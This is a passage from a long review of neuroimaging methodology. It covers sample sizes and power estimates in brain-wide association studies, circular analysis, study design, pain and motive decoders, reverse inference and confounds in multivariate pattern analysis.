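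Unlike a person's genome, brain activity changes over time, and researchers can ethically alter it with therapy, medication or stimulation. The paper therefore recommends that neuroscientists rely less on comparing different people at one time and more on following the same people as their brain activity changes.

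## 2023–2026: how many people a brain-behaviour study needs

In 2022, a paper on inflated effects by Marek and colleagues concluded that studies linking brain scans to differences between people need thousands of participants. Some critics argued that a few hundred people can be enough, and others that even thousands are too few. Both groups found circular calculations in the paper.

### The argument for hundreds

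The case for smaller samples concerns multivariate models. In the 2022 paper by Marek and colleagues, the predictions of these models correlated with the real scores at .46 in the half of the data used for fitting and at .17 in the other half. Marek and colleagues described this gap as inflation. Spisak and colleagues objected that the .46 was not a valid estimate, because it came from scoring each model on its own training data. When they shuffled the scores so that no brain feature could predict them, the correlation in the training data was still about .5.

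Spisak and colleagues then analysed 1,003 adults from the Human Connectome Project and used cross-validation within the first sample. On average, the inflation disappeared at every sample size. Individual small studies still gave widely varying results, and Spisak and colleagues acknowledged that journals could inflate published effect sizes by publishing only the luckier results.

They also estimated how many people a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a relation, and for an 80% chance that a second study of the same size will confirm it. With the algorithm that Marek and colleagues had used, fewer than 500 people were enough for three of six measures: age, general cognitive ability and fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems). With another standard method, between 75 and 500 people were enough for five of the six. Cognitive ability needed 100 people for detection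 and 75 for replication. The sixth measure, a test of inhibition with low reliability, did not reach 80% power even with 500 people.

The number of people a study needs depends mainly on how strong the relation is. Spisak and colleagues calculated that a model that explains 2% of the variation in a score needs about 400 people for 80% power in a replication, and one that explains 1% needs about 800. By this calculation, only models that explain less than 1% need thousands.

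In *Reply to: Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues (2023) answered that cross-validation and testing on a second half of the data both measure how well a model predicts new people, so the two estimates were bound to agree and their agreement added no new information. They said they had always judged replication by predictions for new people, so the .46 had not affected their recommendations. They had shown the training scores because published results look much more like training scores than like scores for new people. Published correlations ranged mostly from .25 to .9 and fell as samples grew, although cross-validation was supposed to be standard practice.

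They suspected publication bias and faulty cross-validation, and cited a competition to diagnose autism from brain scans. The longer the competitors worked with the data, the better their cross-validated scores became, but the models with the best scores did worse on data the organisers had held back.

Spisak and colleagues were right that a training score does not estimate an effect, but correcting that score does not change how well models predict new people. To test how large a sample such prediction needs, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues ran their critics' code on the ABCD children, using 64 combinations of a brain measure and a cognitive or mental health score. With 1,000 children for training and another 1,000 for replication, 31% of the combinations replicated. With 500 in each sample, 14% did, and with 75 none did. The strongest relation, between connectivity and cognitive ability,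 needed 200 in each sample to replicate, and its predictions were about 40% less accurate than in the Human Connectome Project.

Apart from age, the measures Spisak and colleagues chose were all cognitive tests, which brain connectivity predicts unusually well. They warned against generalising too far from a few measures in a high-quality dataset, and the ABCD scans were shorter and came from many scanners. A few hundred people can therefore be enough to predict cognitive ability, but there is little evidence that they are enough for most mental health questionnaires.

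Small multivariate studies also have a downward bias, opposite to the usual inflation, because a model trained on 25 people predicts less accurately than the same model trained on 500. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues showed that averaging 1,000 small studies does not remove this shortfall. For single correlations, averaging many small studies does give the right answer if researchers publish all of them.

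### The same method on random numbers

The argument that thousands of participants are too few concerns univariate studies, which correlate one brain feature at a time with a score. To estimate the power of such studies, Marek and colleagues treated each large dataset as if it were the whole population. They noted which correlations were significant in the full dataset, drew many samples of the same size or smaller from it, and counted how often those correlations were significant again. They sampled with replacement, so one person could appear several times in a sample.

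Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet (2025), in *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies*, ran this procedure on random numbers. They simulated 1,000 people, each with 1,225 brain connections and one behavioural score. All true correlations were zero, so only 5% should have been significant in a new sample at a threshold of 0.05. But when they drew samples of 1,000 from the original 1,000 people, the procedure gave a power of 63%. When they simulated new people each time, it gave the correct 5%.

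The false power arises because a resampled correlation contains two layers of sampling error:

1. In the original 1,000 people, chance moves each correlation away from zero, with a standard error of about 1/√1,000, or .032. About 5% of the correlations land more than 1.96 standard errors from zero and count as significant.
2. These significant correlations lie about 2.34 standard errors from zero on average. That distance is entirely noise, but the procedure treats it as a real effect.
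3. Drawing 1,000 people from the same dataset adds a second error of the same size. This error is centred on the first result, not on zero. A correlation at 2.34 stays above 1.96 unless the second error lowers it by more than 0.38, so it is significant again about 65% of the time.

Averaging over all the significant correlations gives about 64%, close to the simulated 63%. The data used for selection shared noise with the data used for testing, which is also why the 2009 decoder could classify random numbers.

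The problem shrinks when the new samples are much smaller than the original dataset. The variance of the first error is 1/1,000. In a resample of 100 people, the variance of the second error is 1/100, ten times larger, so the first error matters much less. Burns and colleagues recommend drawing samples of no more than about 10% of the full dataset. This recommendation assumes a Bonferroni correction. Without one, random numbers would give an apparent power of about 12% at that size instead of 5%.

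Burns and colleagues also simulated data in which 500 of 55,278 correlations were real. The procedure overestimated power when the full dataset had too few people to detect the real correlations, and slightly underestimated it when the dataset had plenty. Researchers would therefore have to know their power was high before they could trust a high estimate of it, which Burns and colleagues called circular reasoning.

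This circularity did more damage than the training scores that Spisak and colleagues had objected to. Marek and colleagues labelled those scores clearly and didn't rely on them, but they did rely on the power estimates, which made univariate studies look more dependable than they are. For the 3,928 ABCD children, they reported power of about 68% after a Bonferroni correction. On random numbers, the procedure gives around 60% at every threshold that any correlation passes, so the 68% is hardly evidence of anything. When Marek and colleagues drew samples of 4,000, close to the 10% limit, from the 32,572 people in UK Biobank, power was only about 1%. Burns and colleagues concluded that the largest effects may replicate well with 4,000 people, but that univariate studies in general need tens of thousands.

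The contrast between 68% and 1% exaggerates the bias, because the two figures concern different effects. At a significance threshold of 0.0000001, a correlation has to reach about .085 among the 3,928 children in the ABCD data, but only about .03 among the 32,572 adults in UK Biobank. Many of the effects counted in UK Biobank were therefore too weak to count in the ABCD data. The simulation establishes the bias without this comparison. The figure of tens of thousands of participants, however, applies to finding correlations so weak that some explain only about 0.1% of the differences between people.

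### Removing noise from the estimates

A 2026 analysis reached a similar figure for psychological measures without resampling. *Effect sizes in human functional neuroimaging* covers 63 analyses of seven datasets with 52,979 people in total. Its method starts from the fact that noise makes effects across the brain look more varied than they are:

observed variance = true variance + c/n

Here n is the number of people and c is a constant that depends on the type of comparison, about 4 for comparisons between people. The researchers measured the spread of effects, expressed as d, the standardised difference, in datasets of different sizes and estimated what would remain with an unlimited number of people. If the true effects have a standard deviation of .04, the effects measured in a study of 1,000 people will have a standard deviation of √(.04² + 4/1,000), or about .075, which makes them look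 almost twice as large as they are.

After this correction, more than 99% of the relations between brain function and psychological measures had a d below 0.2, and only about 1% exceeded 0.1, which corresponds to a correlation of about .05. Detecting half of them with 80% power would take more than 16,000 people, even without correcting for multiple tests. Other kinds of effect need fewer:

| People needed to detect half of all effects | No correction | False discovery rate | Bonferroni |
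|---|---|---|---|
| Physical measures, such as age or body mass index | 2,000 | 4,000 | 13,000 |
| Changes in connectivity during a task | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Changes in activation during a task | 700 | 800 | 3,500 |

These numbers are high because detecting half of all effects means detecting many weak ones. Fewer than 25 people can be enough to detect some of the strongest responses to a task. Multivariate tests needed no more than 100 people for psychological measures, but they show only that some combination of brain features is related to the score, so two studies can both find a relationship even if their patterns are opposite.

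Winkler, Pine and Linke questioned whether larger samples were the right response. They argued that the traits and symptoms psychologists measure may not correspond to anything current scanners can detect, in which case scanning more people would only make negligible effects statistically significant. They thought new ways of measuring brain tissue and more reliable questionnaires were more likely to help. Their pessimism is more justified for mental health scores than for cognitive ability, which models do predict in new people.

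A laboratory with a small sample also needs a way to tell whether its estimate is inflated. Goltermann, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies*, tried cross-validation on single voxels, where researchers rarely use it. They related body mass index to grey matter in 3,401 adults. The strongest correlation at any voxel was −.19, which accounts for 3.6% of the variation. In samples of 25 people drawn from the same data, estimates for that voxel ranged from −.73 to +.60.

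For each sample, they fitted the relation on four fifths of the people and measured how much variation it explained in the remaining fifth. This score can be negative, because a badly fitted line predicts worse than guessing the average. It was usually negative in small samples, which showed that the high estimates were unreliable. The score became dependably positive at 100 people for relations that explained 2.4% or 3.6% of the variation, at 150 people for one that explained 1.6%, and at 400 people for one that explained 0.5%. It never became dependably positive for a voxel with no relation to body mass index.

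A negative score does not show that an effect is absent, because in small samples even the strongest relation was hard to distinguish from no relation. The check also works only if the test data play no part in choosing the voxel. A researcher who searched the whole brain for the highest correlation and then cross-validated it at that voxel would repeat the circular step from the decoders of 2009.

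### Making the effect easier to detect

Researchers can also design a study so that the correlation itself is higher. A correlation depends on how much people differ in the trait, as well as on how closely the trait is tied to the brain. If b is the change in the brain measure for each unit of the trait, s is the standard deviation of the trait, and e is the standard deviation of everything else that affects the brain measure, then

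r = bs / √(b²s² + e²)

Suppose a trait correlates with a brain measure at .10 in an ordinary sample. If researchers recruit more people with very high and very low trait scores, so that the standard deviation of those scores becomes 1.5 times as large, the correlation rises to about .15. The number of people needed for 80% power then falls from about 780 to about 350.

Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, used real scans to test how the choice of participants changes effect sizes. In UK Biobank, choosing mostly the youngest and oldest people made the effect of age on grey matter volume 60% larger than choosing mostly people near the middle of the age range. Fewer than 100 people were then enough for 80% replicability, instead of about 200. In the ABCD data, which included cognitive and mental health scores,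 choosing people at the extremes strengthened 72% of the associations. For more than half, the effect size rose by a factor of at least 1.4.

The link between brain and trait is no stronger in such a study, since b has not changed. The correlation of .15 is accurate for the people scanned but too high for the general population. Kang and colleagues note that weighting the participants can recover the population correlation.

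Scanning the same people again can also increase effect sizes, but it can reduce them too. Across the 63 datasets that Kang and colleagues compared, the standardised effect of age on grey matter was .39 in studies with repeated scans and .08 in studies with one scan per person. In the ABCD data, however, adding repeated scans weakened many relations between brain structure and behaviour. A child's test score can change with sleep or the time of day, while grey matter volume hardly changes, so the two are only weakly related within each child. The usual statistical models assume that this relation is the same as the stronger one between children, and so they average the two. Estimating them separately solves the problem.

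More reliable questionnaires and tests can reduce the number of participants a study needs by thousands. Gell and colleagues predicted age from brain connectivity in UK Biobank and added random noise to the ages to make them less reliable. With a reliability of .81, a model trained on 652 people explained 15% of the variation. With a reliability of .49, which is common for behavioural tests, a model trained on about 4,450 people explained 14%. The advantage was smaller for grip strength, which is less closely related to connectivity, and models trained on the more reliable data still required at least half as many people. Larger samples always improved predictions, but only slightly when the measures were unreliable.

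Scan time matters for the same reason. *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* (Ooi, Orban and colleagues, 2025) works out how to divide a budget between more people and longer scans. In the paper's model, one part of the uncertainty in a prediction shrinks as the number of people, N, grows. Another part shrinks as the total scan time, N × T, grows, where T is the time per person. When scans are short, the second part is much larger, so doubling the scan length helps almost as much as doubling the number of people. Once scans are long enough to make the brain measure reliable, only adding people helps much.

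The model fitted 76 measures from nine datasets well. In the Human Connectome Project, with 200 people and 14-minute scans, predictions of cognitive ability correlated at .33 with the real scores. Increasing the scans to 58 minutes raised the correlation to .40, and increasing the sample to 700 people raised it to .45.

More people are therefore better than longer scans if both cost the same, but recruiting and testing each new participant also costs money. Suppose this comes to $500 per person and scanning costs $500 an hour. With $1 million, a team could scan 1,714 people for ten minutes each or 1,333 people for 30 minutes each. The longer scans would produce more than twice as much data in total, about 670 hours instead of 290. Ooi and colleagues found that 30 minutes was the most economical length on average and reduced costs by 22% compared with ten minutes. Scanning for too long wasted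 less money than stopping too early, and 50-minute scans still saved 18%.

Even with 30-minute scans, a study needed about 900 people to reach 80% of the highest accuracy possible for a measure, and about 2,500 to reach 90%. For example, if the best possible correlation between predicted and real scores is .30, a study with 900 people will reach about .24.

No study design can help much if the brain measure has little to do with the trait. Kotikalapudi, Kincses and colleagues tested how well 58 measures could be predicted from diffusion scans, which trace the brain's white-matter connections, in *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models* (2025). They drew two samples of up to 425 people each and counted a measure as replicable if a significant prediction in one sample had more than an 80% chance of being significant in the other. By this standard, 21 of the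 58 measures (36%) were replicable with at least one of five ways of describing the connections. These were 16 of the 32 stable traits, such as cognitive ability and strength, but only 5 of the 26 changeable states, such as emotions.

Kotikalapudi and colleagues suggest that white matter changes too slowly to reflect a passing mood. The scans explained less than 2% of the variation in measures that needed more than 400 people. Most of the successful predictions also partly reflected the volume inside the skull, so the connections may be less informative than they appear.

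### A pain decoder trained on 20 people

A decoder of changes within a person can work with far fewer people. The neurologic pain signature, which Wager and colleagues published in 2013, is a linear decoder with fixed weights for voxels across the brain. The weighted sum of a person's brain activity measures how strongly the pain pattern is present. Spisak and colleagues, including Wager, gave it as an example of a model that needed as few as 20 people for training. They cited a reliability of .84 and an effect size of 2.3 standard deviations in 20 independent studies with more than 600 participants. In the 2026 analysis, effect sizes for psychological differences between people almost never reached a tenth of that effect size.

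*Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* summarises the first four studies. In 90 to 100% of the people tested, the signature distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth, from waiting for pain and from remembering it. It also distinguished pain from the response to upsetting pictures related to social rejection, which the 2003 ball-tossing study had compared with physical pain. The signature followed people's reports of pain more closely than it followed the strength of the stimulus, and an opioid painkiller weakened it substantially.

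A more demanding test compared different people in different laboratories. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* covers 18 studies of 15 people each, six on pain and 12 on unpleasant emotions or mental effort. The signature correctly classified 73% of the pain responses and 92% of the others. Its overall accuracy was 86%, compared with the 67% that would result from labelling every response "no pain", since two thirds of the studies involved no pain.

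The signature is also much less precise for a single painful stimulus than for an average of many. In *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception*, the signature and a second pain decoder together explained about 26% of the variation in people's ratings of single painful stimuli. When the researchers averaged 25 trials with similar ratings, the two decoders explained 89%.

The signature could succeed with 20 people because pain changes brain activity a lot, and because comparing each person with and without pain removes the stable differences between people. Later teams could also apply the published weights to new volunteers without choosing any voxels, so their results avoid the circular selection that inflated the correlations of the early 2000s.

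This record does not justify using small samples to predict who is more sensitive to pain, which requires comparing people with one another. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) combined six datasets with 1,046 people for that purpose in *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*. The signature also does not capture everything about pain. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* reports that existing pain decoders could not predict how much pain showed on people's faces.

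### What researchers did in 2024

Two years after the call for thousands of participants, most studies of differences between people were still small. In *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, Wacker, Paul and Scharfenecker (2026) reviewed 515 studies published that year that related brain measures to psychological differences. About two thirds used MRI, and most of the rest recorded electrical activity at the scalp. The median sample was 101 people overall and 80 in the 399 studies that appeared to have collected new data. Only two of those 399 had 80% power to detect a correlation of .10, and about 83% had less than 80% power even for a correlation of .20.

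Yet 96% of the 515 studies reported at least one significant association. With 80 people, a correlation has to reach about .22 to be significant. A single test therefore has only about a 14% chance of detecting a true correlation of .10, and a study that does detect it will report it as at least twice as strong as it is.

Wacker and colleagues concluded that most of the reported associations are probably false positives. Their figures do not establish this, because most studies tested many associations. If a study of 80 people tests 20 independent correlations, each with a true value of .10, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one significant correlation. Many of the published associations could therefore be real but greatly exaggerated, though readers cannot tell which ones are real because the studies ran so many tests on so few people.

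Preregistration would make this easier, but only 26 of the studies (5%) mentioned it. Of these, 81% reported any significant association, compared with 97% of the others. Only 12 found a significant association that had been predicted in advance, which is 2.3% of all 515 studies. Three studies tried to replicate earlier work, and none confirmed the effect being tested. Preregistered studies were no larger than the rest, and more than half were registered after at least some of the data had been collected.

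Money only partly explains the small samples. Wacker and colleagues calculated that the resources for the 318 smallest new studies could have supported 63 studies of 343 people each, enough to detect a correlation of .15 with 80% power. They also recommended keeping the questionnaire scores shuffled until every step of the analysis is fixed, which takes little effort and prevents anyone from adjusting the analysis to improve the result. None of the 515 studies reported doing this.

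One of the 12 successful preregistered studies showed how to test a multivariate model without any data leakage. Kincses and colleagues trained a model to predict how well people learn from pain, then publicly registered every processing step and every weight before collecting data from 49 new people. The prediction held in the new group.

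## What an unbiased accuracy shows about a motive

When a model with fixed weights predicts a label in new people, circular analysis hasn't inflated its accuracy. But the accuracy only measures how well a signal predicts the label, not whether the signal is the mental state the label names. That is especially hard to establish for motives, because nobody can observe a motive directly and people are often wrong about their own.

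In *The brain's functional network architecture reveals human motives* (2016), Grit Hein, Ernst Fehr and three colleagues asked whether brain scans could distinguish two reasons for the same generous act. The reasons were empathy with someone in pain and reciprocity, the wish to repay a kindness.

### Two reasons for the same gift

The researchers randomly assigned 18 people to an empathy group and 16 to a reciprocity group. Each participant met two partners, who were secretly working for the experimenters. In the empathy group, the participant watched one partner, but not the other, receive painful shocks. In the reciprocity group, one partner gave up money several times to spare the participant a shock, and the other did not. The second partner in each group served as a baseline. Participants in both groups received the same number of shocks themselves.

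In the scanner, participants repeatedly chose between an option that paid them more and one that paid a partner more. Both groups were more generous to the first partner than to the baseline partner, by about the same amount. A decoder given only this increase in generosity identified a participant's group correctly 41% of the time. Average brain activity during generous choices did not differ significantly between the groups either, even without a correction for multiple tests.

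Hein and colleagues therefore looked at how three regions influenced one another: the anterior cingulate, the anterior insula and the ventral striatum, a deep structure that responds to rewards. They used a dynamic causal model, which describes how activity in each region changes under the influence of the others. In simplified form, the equation for the insula is

rate of change of insula activity = a × cingulate activity + c × outside input − d × insula activity

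Cingulate activity tends to raise insula activity when *a* is positive and lower it when *a* is negative. Software searches for the values that best reproduce the recorded BOLD signal. The full model had four connections between regions and three outside inputs, which gave seven numbers per person. The researchers estimated these numbers once for generous choices towards the first partner and once for the baseline partner, then subtracted the second set from the first.

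They then trained a decoder on these differences and tested it on people whose data had not been used in training. It identified the group with 68.4% accuracy (p = .016), compared with 50% for guessing. A decoder that used the amount of activity in the same three regions scored 55.2%, which was not significant.

The paper also reports an accuracy of 77% for a decoder that used only three of the seven numbers. The researchers ranked the numbers by their average weight in the decoder, added them one at a time and picked the combination with the highest accuracy. The ranking appears to have used everyone's data, so the 77% has much the same weakness as the retracted decoder of suicidal thoughts. The 68.4% does not depend on this selection, although with 34 people its 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way.

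### What the decoder's label records

Because the researchers randomly assigned people to groups, the decoder's success is evidence that the two experiences affected connectivity differently. Few studies of motives can support such a claim. But the label records which experience a person had, not why that person gave money, and the decoder could have used anything that differed between the two experiences.

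Being spared pain by a stranger may cause relief and gratitude. Participants also liked the partner who had helped them more than the baseline partner. The connection with the largest weight in the decoder ran from the insula to the ventral striatum, and it was stronger in people who liked the helpful partner more (r = .59 among 16 people). Hein and colleagues used this correlation to help interpret what the connection does. The correlation also suggests a rival explanation, that the decoder detected liking, which people can feel without any need to repay the person they like.

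The label can also be wrong about individual choices. Participants sometimes gave to the baseline partner, who had done nothing for them, so some of their gifts to the helpful partner probably came from general generosity. Hein and colleagues argued that asking people about their motives is uninformative because people often cannot identify them by introspection. If so, there is no simple way to check whether the decoder was right about a particular person.

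The decoder also has only two possible outputs, so it would classify someone who gave money to impress the experimenters as acting from either empathy or reciprocity. It may not even detect empathy, because the average network during empathy-driven giving did not differ significantly from the network during ordinary giving to the baseline partner. The decoder may only have been separating reciprocity from everything else.

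The decoder's weights are also an unreliable guide to how the brain produces a motive. Suppose one signal contains the state of interest plus some noise, and a second contains only the same noise. The best decoder subtracts the second signal from the first, so the second gets a large weight although it carries no information about the state. This may be why the connection from the cingulate to the insula had the second-largest weight, even though its average strength after either experience was not significantly different from baseline. *A critique of multi-voxel pattern analysis* argues more generally that decoders do not reliably show what information the brain uses or where that information is.

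The University of Zurich's announcement also highlighted the finding that selfish people resembled prosocial people in both behaviour and connectivity after the empathy experience. The researchers had classed people as selfish if they gave relatively little to the baseline partner. Some of these people probably gave little by chance, and would have given more to any other partner. But that would have made selfish people more generous after the reciprocity experience too, and they were not, so the difference between the two experiences may be real. However, the comparison divides 34 people into four groups of seven to nine.

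No other laboratory seems to have tested the trained decoder on new participants. A 2025 review, *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*, describes several studies that linked generosity to connections between other pairs of brain regions. These studies support the general idea that connectivity matters for altruism, but they do not test whether this decoder can identify a motive.

### Reasoning backwards from brain activity

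Anyone who takes activity in the ventral striatum as a sign of liking or reward is making a reverse inference, which means inferring a particular mental process from activity in a brain area. Poldrack's *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006) gives an example that also concerns a motive. In one study, people could punish a player who had cheated them. Part of the striatum became active when the punishment was effective, and the researchers concluded that punishing cheats is rewarding.

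The conclusion does not follow logically. Rewards may activate the striatum, but other things may activate it too. Bayes' rule shows how much the activity should change one's mind. If X is the mental process and Z is activity in the area, then

P(X given Z) = P(Z given X) × P(X) / [P(Z given X) × P(X) + P(Z given not X) × P(not X)]

Suppose an area is active in 60% of tasks that involve a process and in 30% of tasks that do not. If the process seemed as likely as not beforehand, activity raises its probability to

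(.60 × .50) / (.60 × .50 + .30 × .50) = .67

The area responds twice as often when the process is present as when it is absent. If the process had only a 10% chance of being present beforehand, activity raises that chance to 18%, so the process is still probably absent.

Poldrack estimated these quantities for Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that many researchers associate with language, using a database of 3,222 comparisons between tasks. The area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8%). Activity there therefore raises the probability that a comparison involves language from a prior of 50% to 69%, which is weak evidence even for one of the best-known links between a brain region and a function. The evidence was stronger for a smaller region and weaker for a larger one.

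He suggested two ways to strengthen a reverse inference. Researchers can look for a more selective signal, perhaps in a network of regions rather than a single one. They can also choose a task that already makes the process likely, or collect behavioural evidence for it.

The same calculation applies to a decoder's output. Suppose a motive decoder outputs "reciprocity" for 70% of people who want to repay a kindness and for 60% of people who merely like their partner. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, that output raises the probability of reciprocity only from 50% to 54%. The 68.4% accuracy does not measure the second rate, because the study did not include a group that liked the partner for some other reason.

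### Does rejection hurt like a burn?

The most prominent dispute about reverse inference is over the claim that social rejection shares a brain signature with physical pain. The 2003 ball-tossing study, which reported the circular correlation of .88, relied on the anterior cingulate's known response to pain. Kross and colleagues took the argument further in *Social rejection shares somatosensory representations with physical pain* (2011). They scanned people who had recently gone through an unwanted break-up while showing them a photograph of their ex-partner. The photographs activated areas that process the physical sensation of pain as well as its unpleasantness.

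The evidence for overlap was somewhat inconsistent. According to *Pain Processing after Social Exclusion and Its Relation to Rejection Sensitivity*, a meta-analysis of rejection studies confirmed activity in the anterior insula, but the activity it found in the anterior cingulate was lower down than in the 2003 study. Even perfect overlap would be weak evidence, because a region contains many millions of neurons, and pain and rejection could activate different ones.

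*Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection* (Woo, Koban and colleagues, 2014) tested this possibility with decoders. Sixty people with a recent break-up looked at photographs of their ex-partner and of a friend, and felt painful heat and harmless warmth on the forearm. They rated the heat and the ex-partner's photograph as about equally unpleasant. The researchers trained one decoder to recognise pain and another to recognise rejection, and tested both on people left out of the training.

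| | Painful heat or warmth | Ex-partner or friend | Painful heat or ex-partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain decoder | 92% | 59% | 100% |
| Rejection decoder | 59% | 80% | 88% |

The pain decoder detected pain and the rejection decoder detected rejection, but neither was significantly better than chance at detecting the other experience. This rules out both decoders measuring only distress. If they did, the pain decoder's results would imply that the heat was more distressing than the photographs, and the rejection decoder's would imply the opposite.

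The result does not exclude all overlap. The 95% interval around the 59% runs from 47% to 72%, so each decoder may respond weakly to the other experience. The researchers had also trained each decoder to reject the other experience, which favours patterns that differ. They therefore trained local decoders without that requirement, and found that patterns transferred between pain and rejection in several areas, including the striatum, but not in the main pain-processing regions.

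For one part of the anterior cingulate, the paper reports accuracies of 85% for pain and 71% for rejection, with no transfer between them. These figures are circular because the researchers chose that part after a search of the same data had shown separate patterns there. The wider search does not have this problem.

Forty of the 60 people had been in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, who had interpreted the overlapping activity as a sign of shared representations. In the new study, they withdrew that interpretation and reported that the change came from the new analysis, not from the 20 extra people.

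A later test suggests that the separation is a matter of degree. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* compared brain activity during pain with the neurologic pain signature, the decoder that had succeeded in many independent studies, and with a signature of social rejection. The activity resembled the pain signature about four times as strongly, but its resemblance to the rejection signature was still clearly above zero.

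### Is the anterior cingulate selective for pain?

Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, concluded that pain was the best single description of what the dorsal (upper) part of the anterior cingulate does. They accepted that many tasks activate the region, and asked which process one can infer from its activity. They used Neurosynth, a database that automatically combines the words in more than 10,000 fMRI articles with the brain locations those articles report. At seven of eight points along the region, the evidence for pain was significant, and significantly stronger than the evidence for executive control, conflict or salience (how much something stands out).

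Yarkoni (2015), Neurosynth's creator, rejected this conclusion in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*. He pointed out that the comparison relied on z-scores, which, like p-values, depend on the amount of data as well as the strength of an association, and pain is heavily studied. When he ranked terms by strength instead, others often came ahead of pain. At one location in the brain, "experiencing" scored 86%, pain 82% and "empathic" 81%. He also objected that a comparison with three rival categories cannot establish selectivity when the database contains over 3,000 terms.

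Lieberman and Eisenberger used z-scores because strength estimates based on few studies are more likely to be inflated. The highest of 3,000 such estimates will often be inflated by chance, so Yarkoni's rankings are not a reliable guide to what the region does either. His objection to the z-scores still holds, because strong evidence for an association with pain does not show that associations with other processes are weak.

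In *Pain in the ACC?* (2016), Wager, Atlas, Poldrack, Yarkoni and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of 240 studies that had reported activity near one of the seven supposedly pain-selective points. Only 12% of these studies were about pain, while half were about cognition and 20% about social or emotional processes.

The two sides' figures are more compatible than they look. Lieberman and Eisenberger counted 410 pain studies among the 10,903 in the database, or about 4%. If activity near that point raises the probability of pain from 4% to 12%, it multiplies the odds by about 3.5. With a 50% prior, the same evidence would give a probability of about 78%, close to the 82% that Yarkoni found for pain elsewhere in the region. The comparison is rough because one count relies on word use and the other on reading abstracts. But it suggests that the region is more strongly associated with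 pain than with most other topics, and that activity there usually has a cause other than pain. Neurosynth's percentages hide the latter because they set the prior for every term at 50%.

Selectivity for pain would not settle the argument about rejection, because if rejection activates the region without any injury, that could mean either that rejection is a kind of pain or that the region is not selective for pain. Yarkoni also noted that the location reported in the 2003 study lies outside the region that Lieberman and Eisenberger called selective, and that Neurosynth does not significantly associate that location with pain.

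The same problem affects Hein and colleagues' description of empathy as sharing another person's pain. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) found that feeling pain and watching someone else in pain produce separable patterns of brain activity. *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2020) warns that watching pain also causes general arousal, so overlapping activity cannot show that the observer shares the pain.

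### A confound that survives cross-validation

A confound is something that varies with the state of interest and could produce the decoder's success by itself. Cross-validation does not remove confounds, because they are present in the test data too.

Suppose 20 volunteers add on some trials and subtract on others. Ten find subtraction harder, ten find addition harder, and some region becomes more active whenever a person works harder. If the difference in activity is 0.8 standard deviations, a separate decoder for each person can use it to identify the task on about 66% of new trials. Each decoder learns whether high activity means "subtract" or "add" for its own volunteer, and that rule still works in held-out runs. But when the researchers average activity over the whole group, the differences cancel out. They may then conclude that difficulty played no role and that the region contains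 a subtle code for arithmetic. The 2007 study of hidden intentions reported no average differences, but such a result cannot rule out difficulty as the explanation.

Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, found the problem in real scans. Their volunteers switched between rules for responding to a stimulus. In a standard decoding analysis, the rules appeared to be decodable from activity in the prefrontal cortex, but a conventional comparison of average activity showed no effect. Individual volunteers responded more slowly with one rule than the other, though these differences balanced out across the group. When they used regression to remove the effect of reaction time, the decoding results disappeared.

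The prefrontal cortex may still contain information about the rules. If a rule takes longer because it is harder to keep in mind, removing the effect of reaction time may also remove some of the real signal. Neuroskeptic (2013) explains in *fMRI* that Todd and colleagues objected only to the claim that a region "represents" a rule, not to the claim that its activity predicts behaviour. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) likewise describe uncertainty about the source of a decoder's information as a fundamental limitation of the method.

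Researchers have often ignored reaction time. *BOLD Correlates of Trial-by-Trial Reaction Time Variability in Gray and White Matter* cites a survey of 170 fMRI studies, only 9% of which included it in their models. Checking whether it explains a result can be simple. In *Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking*, people took longer on a task about themselves than on one about someone else, and a decoder distinguished the two tasks with 63.1% accuracy. When the researchers sorted the same blocks of trials into slow and fast, a decoder could not distinguish them (51.7%). Speed is therefore an unlikely explanation for the first result, though the check does not cover other differences between the tasks.

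*Decision processes underlying effort avoidance and their relationship with metacognition* reports a control for the appearance of the cues. Everyone saw the same cues, but each person's brain patterns matched that person's own valuations of them better than they matched other people's, so the cues' appearance cannot explain the difference.

Hein and colleagues' decoder is less vulnerable to the problem that Todd and colleagues found, because it was trained on some people and tested on others. Differences that ran in opposite directions in different people would not have improved its accuracy. But the decoder could still have picked up a side effect that the induction produced in most people, such as liking the helpful partner.

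### Tests for a motive decoder

To test whether the decoder is specific to reciprocity, researchers could add people who give for other reasons, such as liking a partner who shares their tastes but has never helped them, or being watched by an audience. They would then measure how often the decoder classifies these people as giving out of reciprocity. Applying Bayes' rule requires this rate, and researchers cannot estimate it by comparing only empathy and reciprocity.

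Confounds are easier to prevent than to remove. Researchers could design the motive inductions so that both groups like their partners equally, feel equally upset and respond equally fast. Statistical adjustment is a weaker alternative because it can also remove part of the motive's signal.

Applying the decoder in a new context, without retraining its weights, would show whether those weights reflect something about reciprocity or only about this experiment. For instance, the partner could give up a rest break instead of money, and the participant could repay the favour with effort. The decoder might fail this test, as the decoder of intentions did in a second context.

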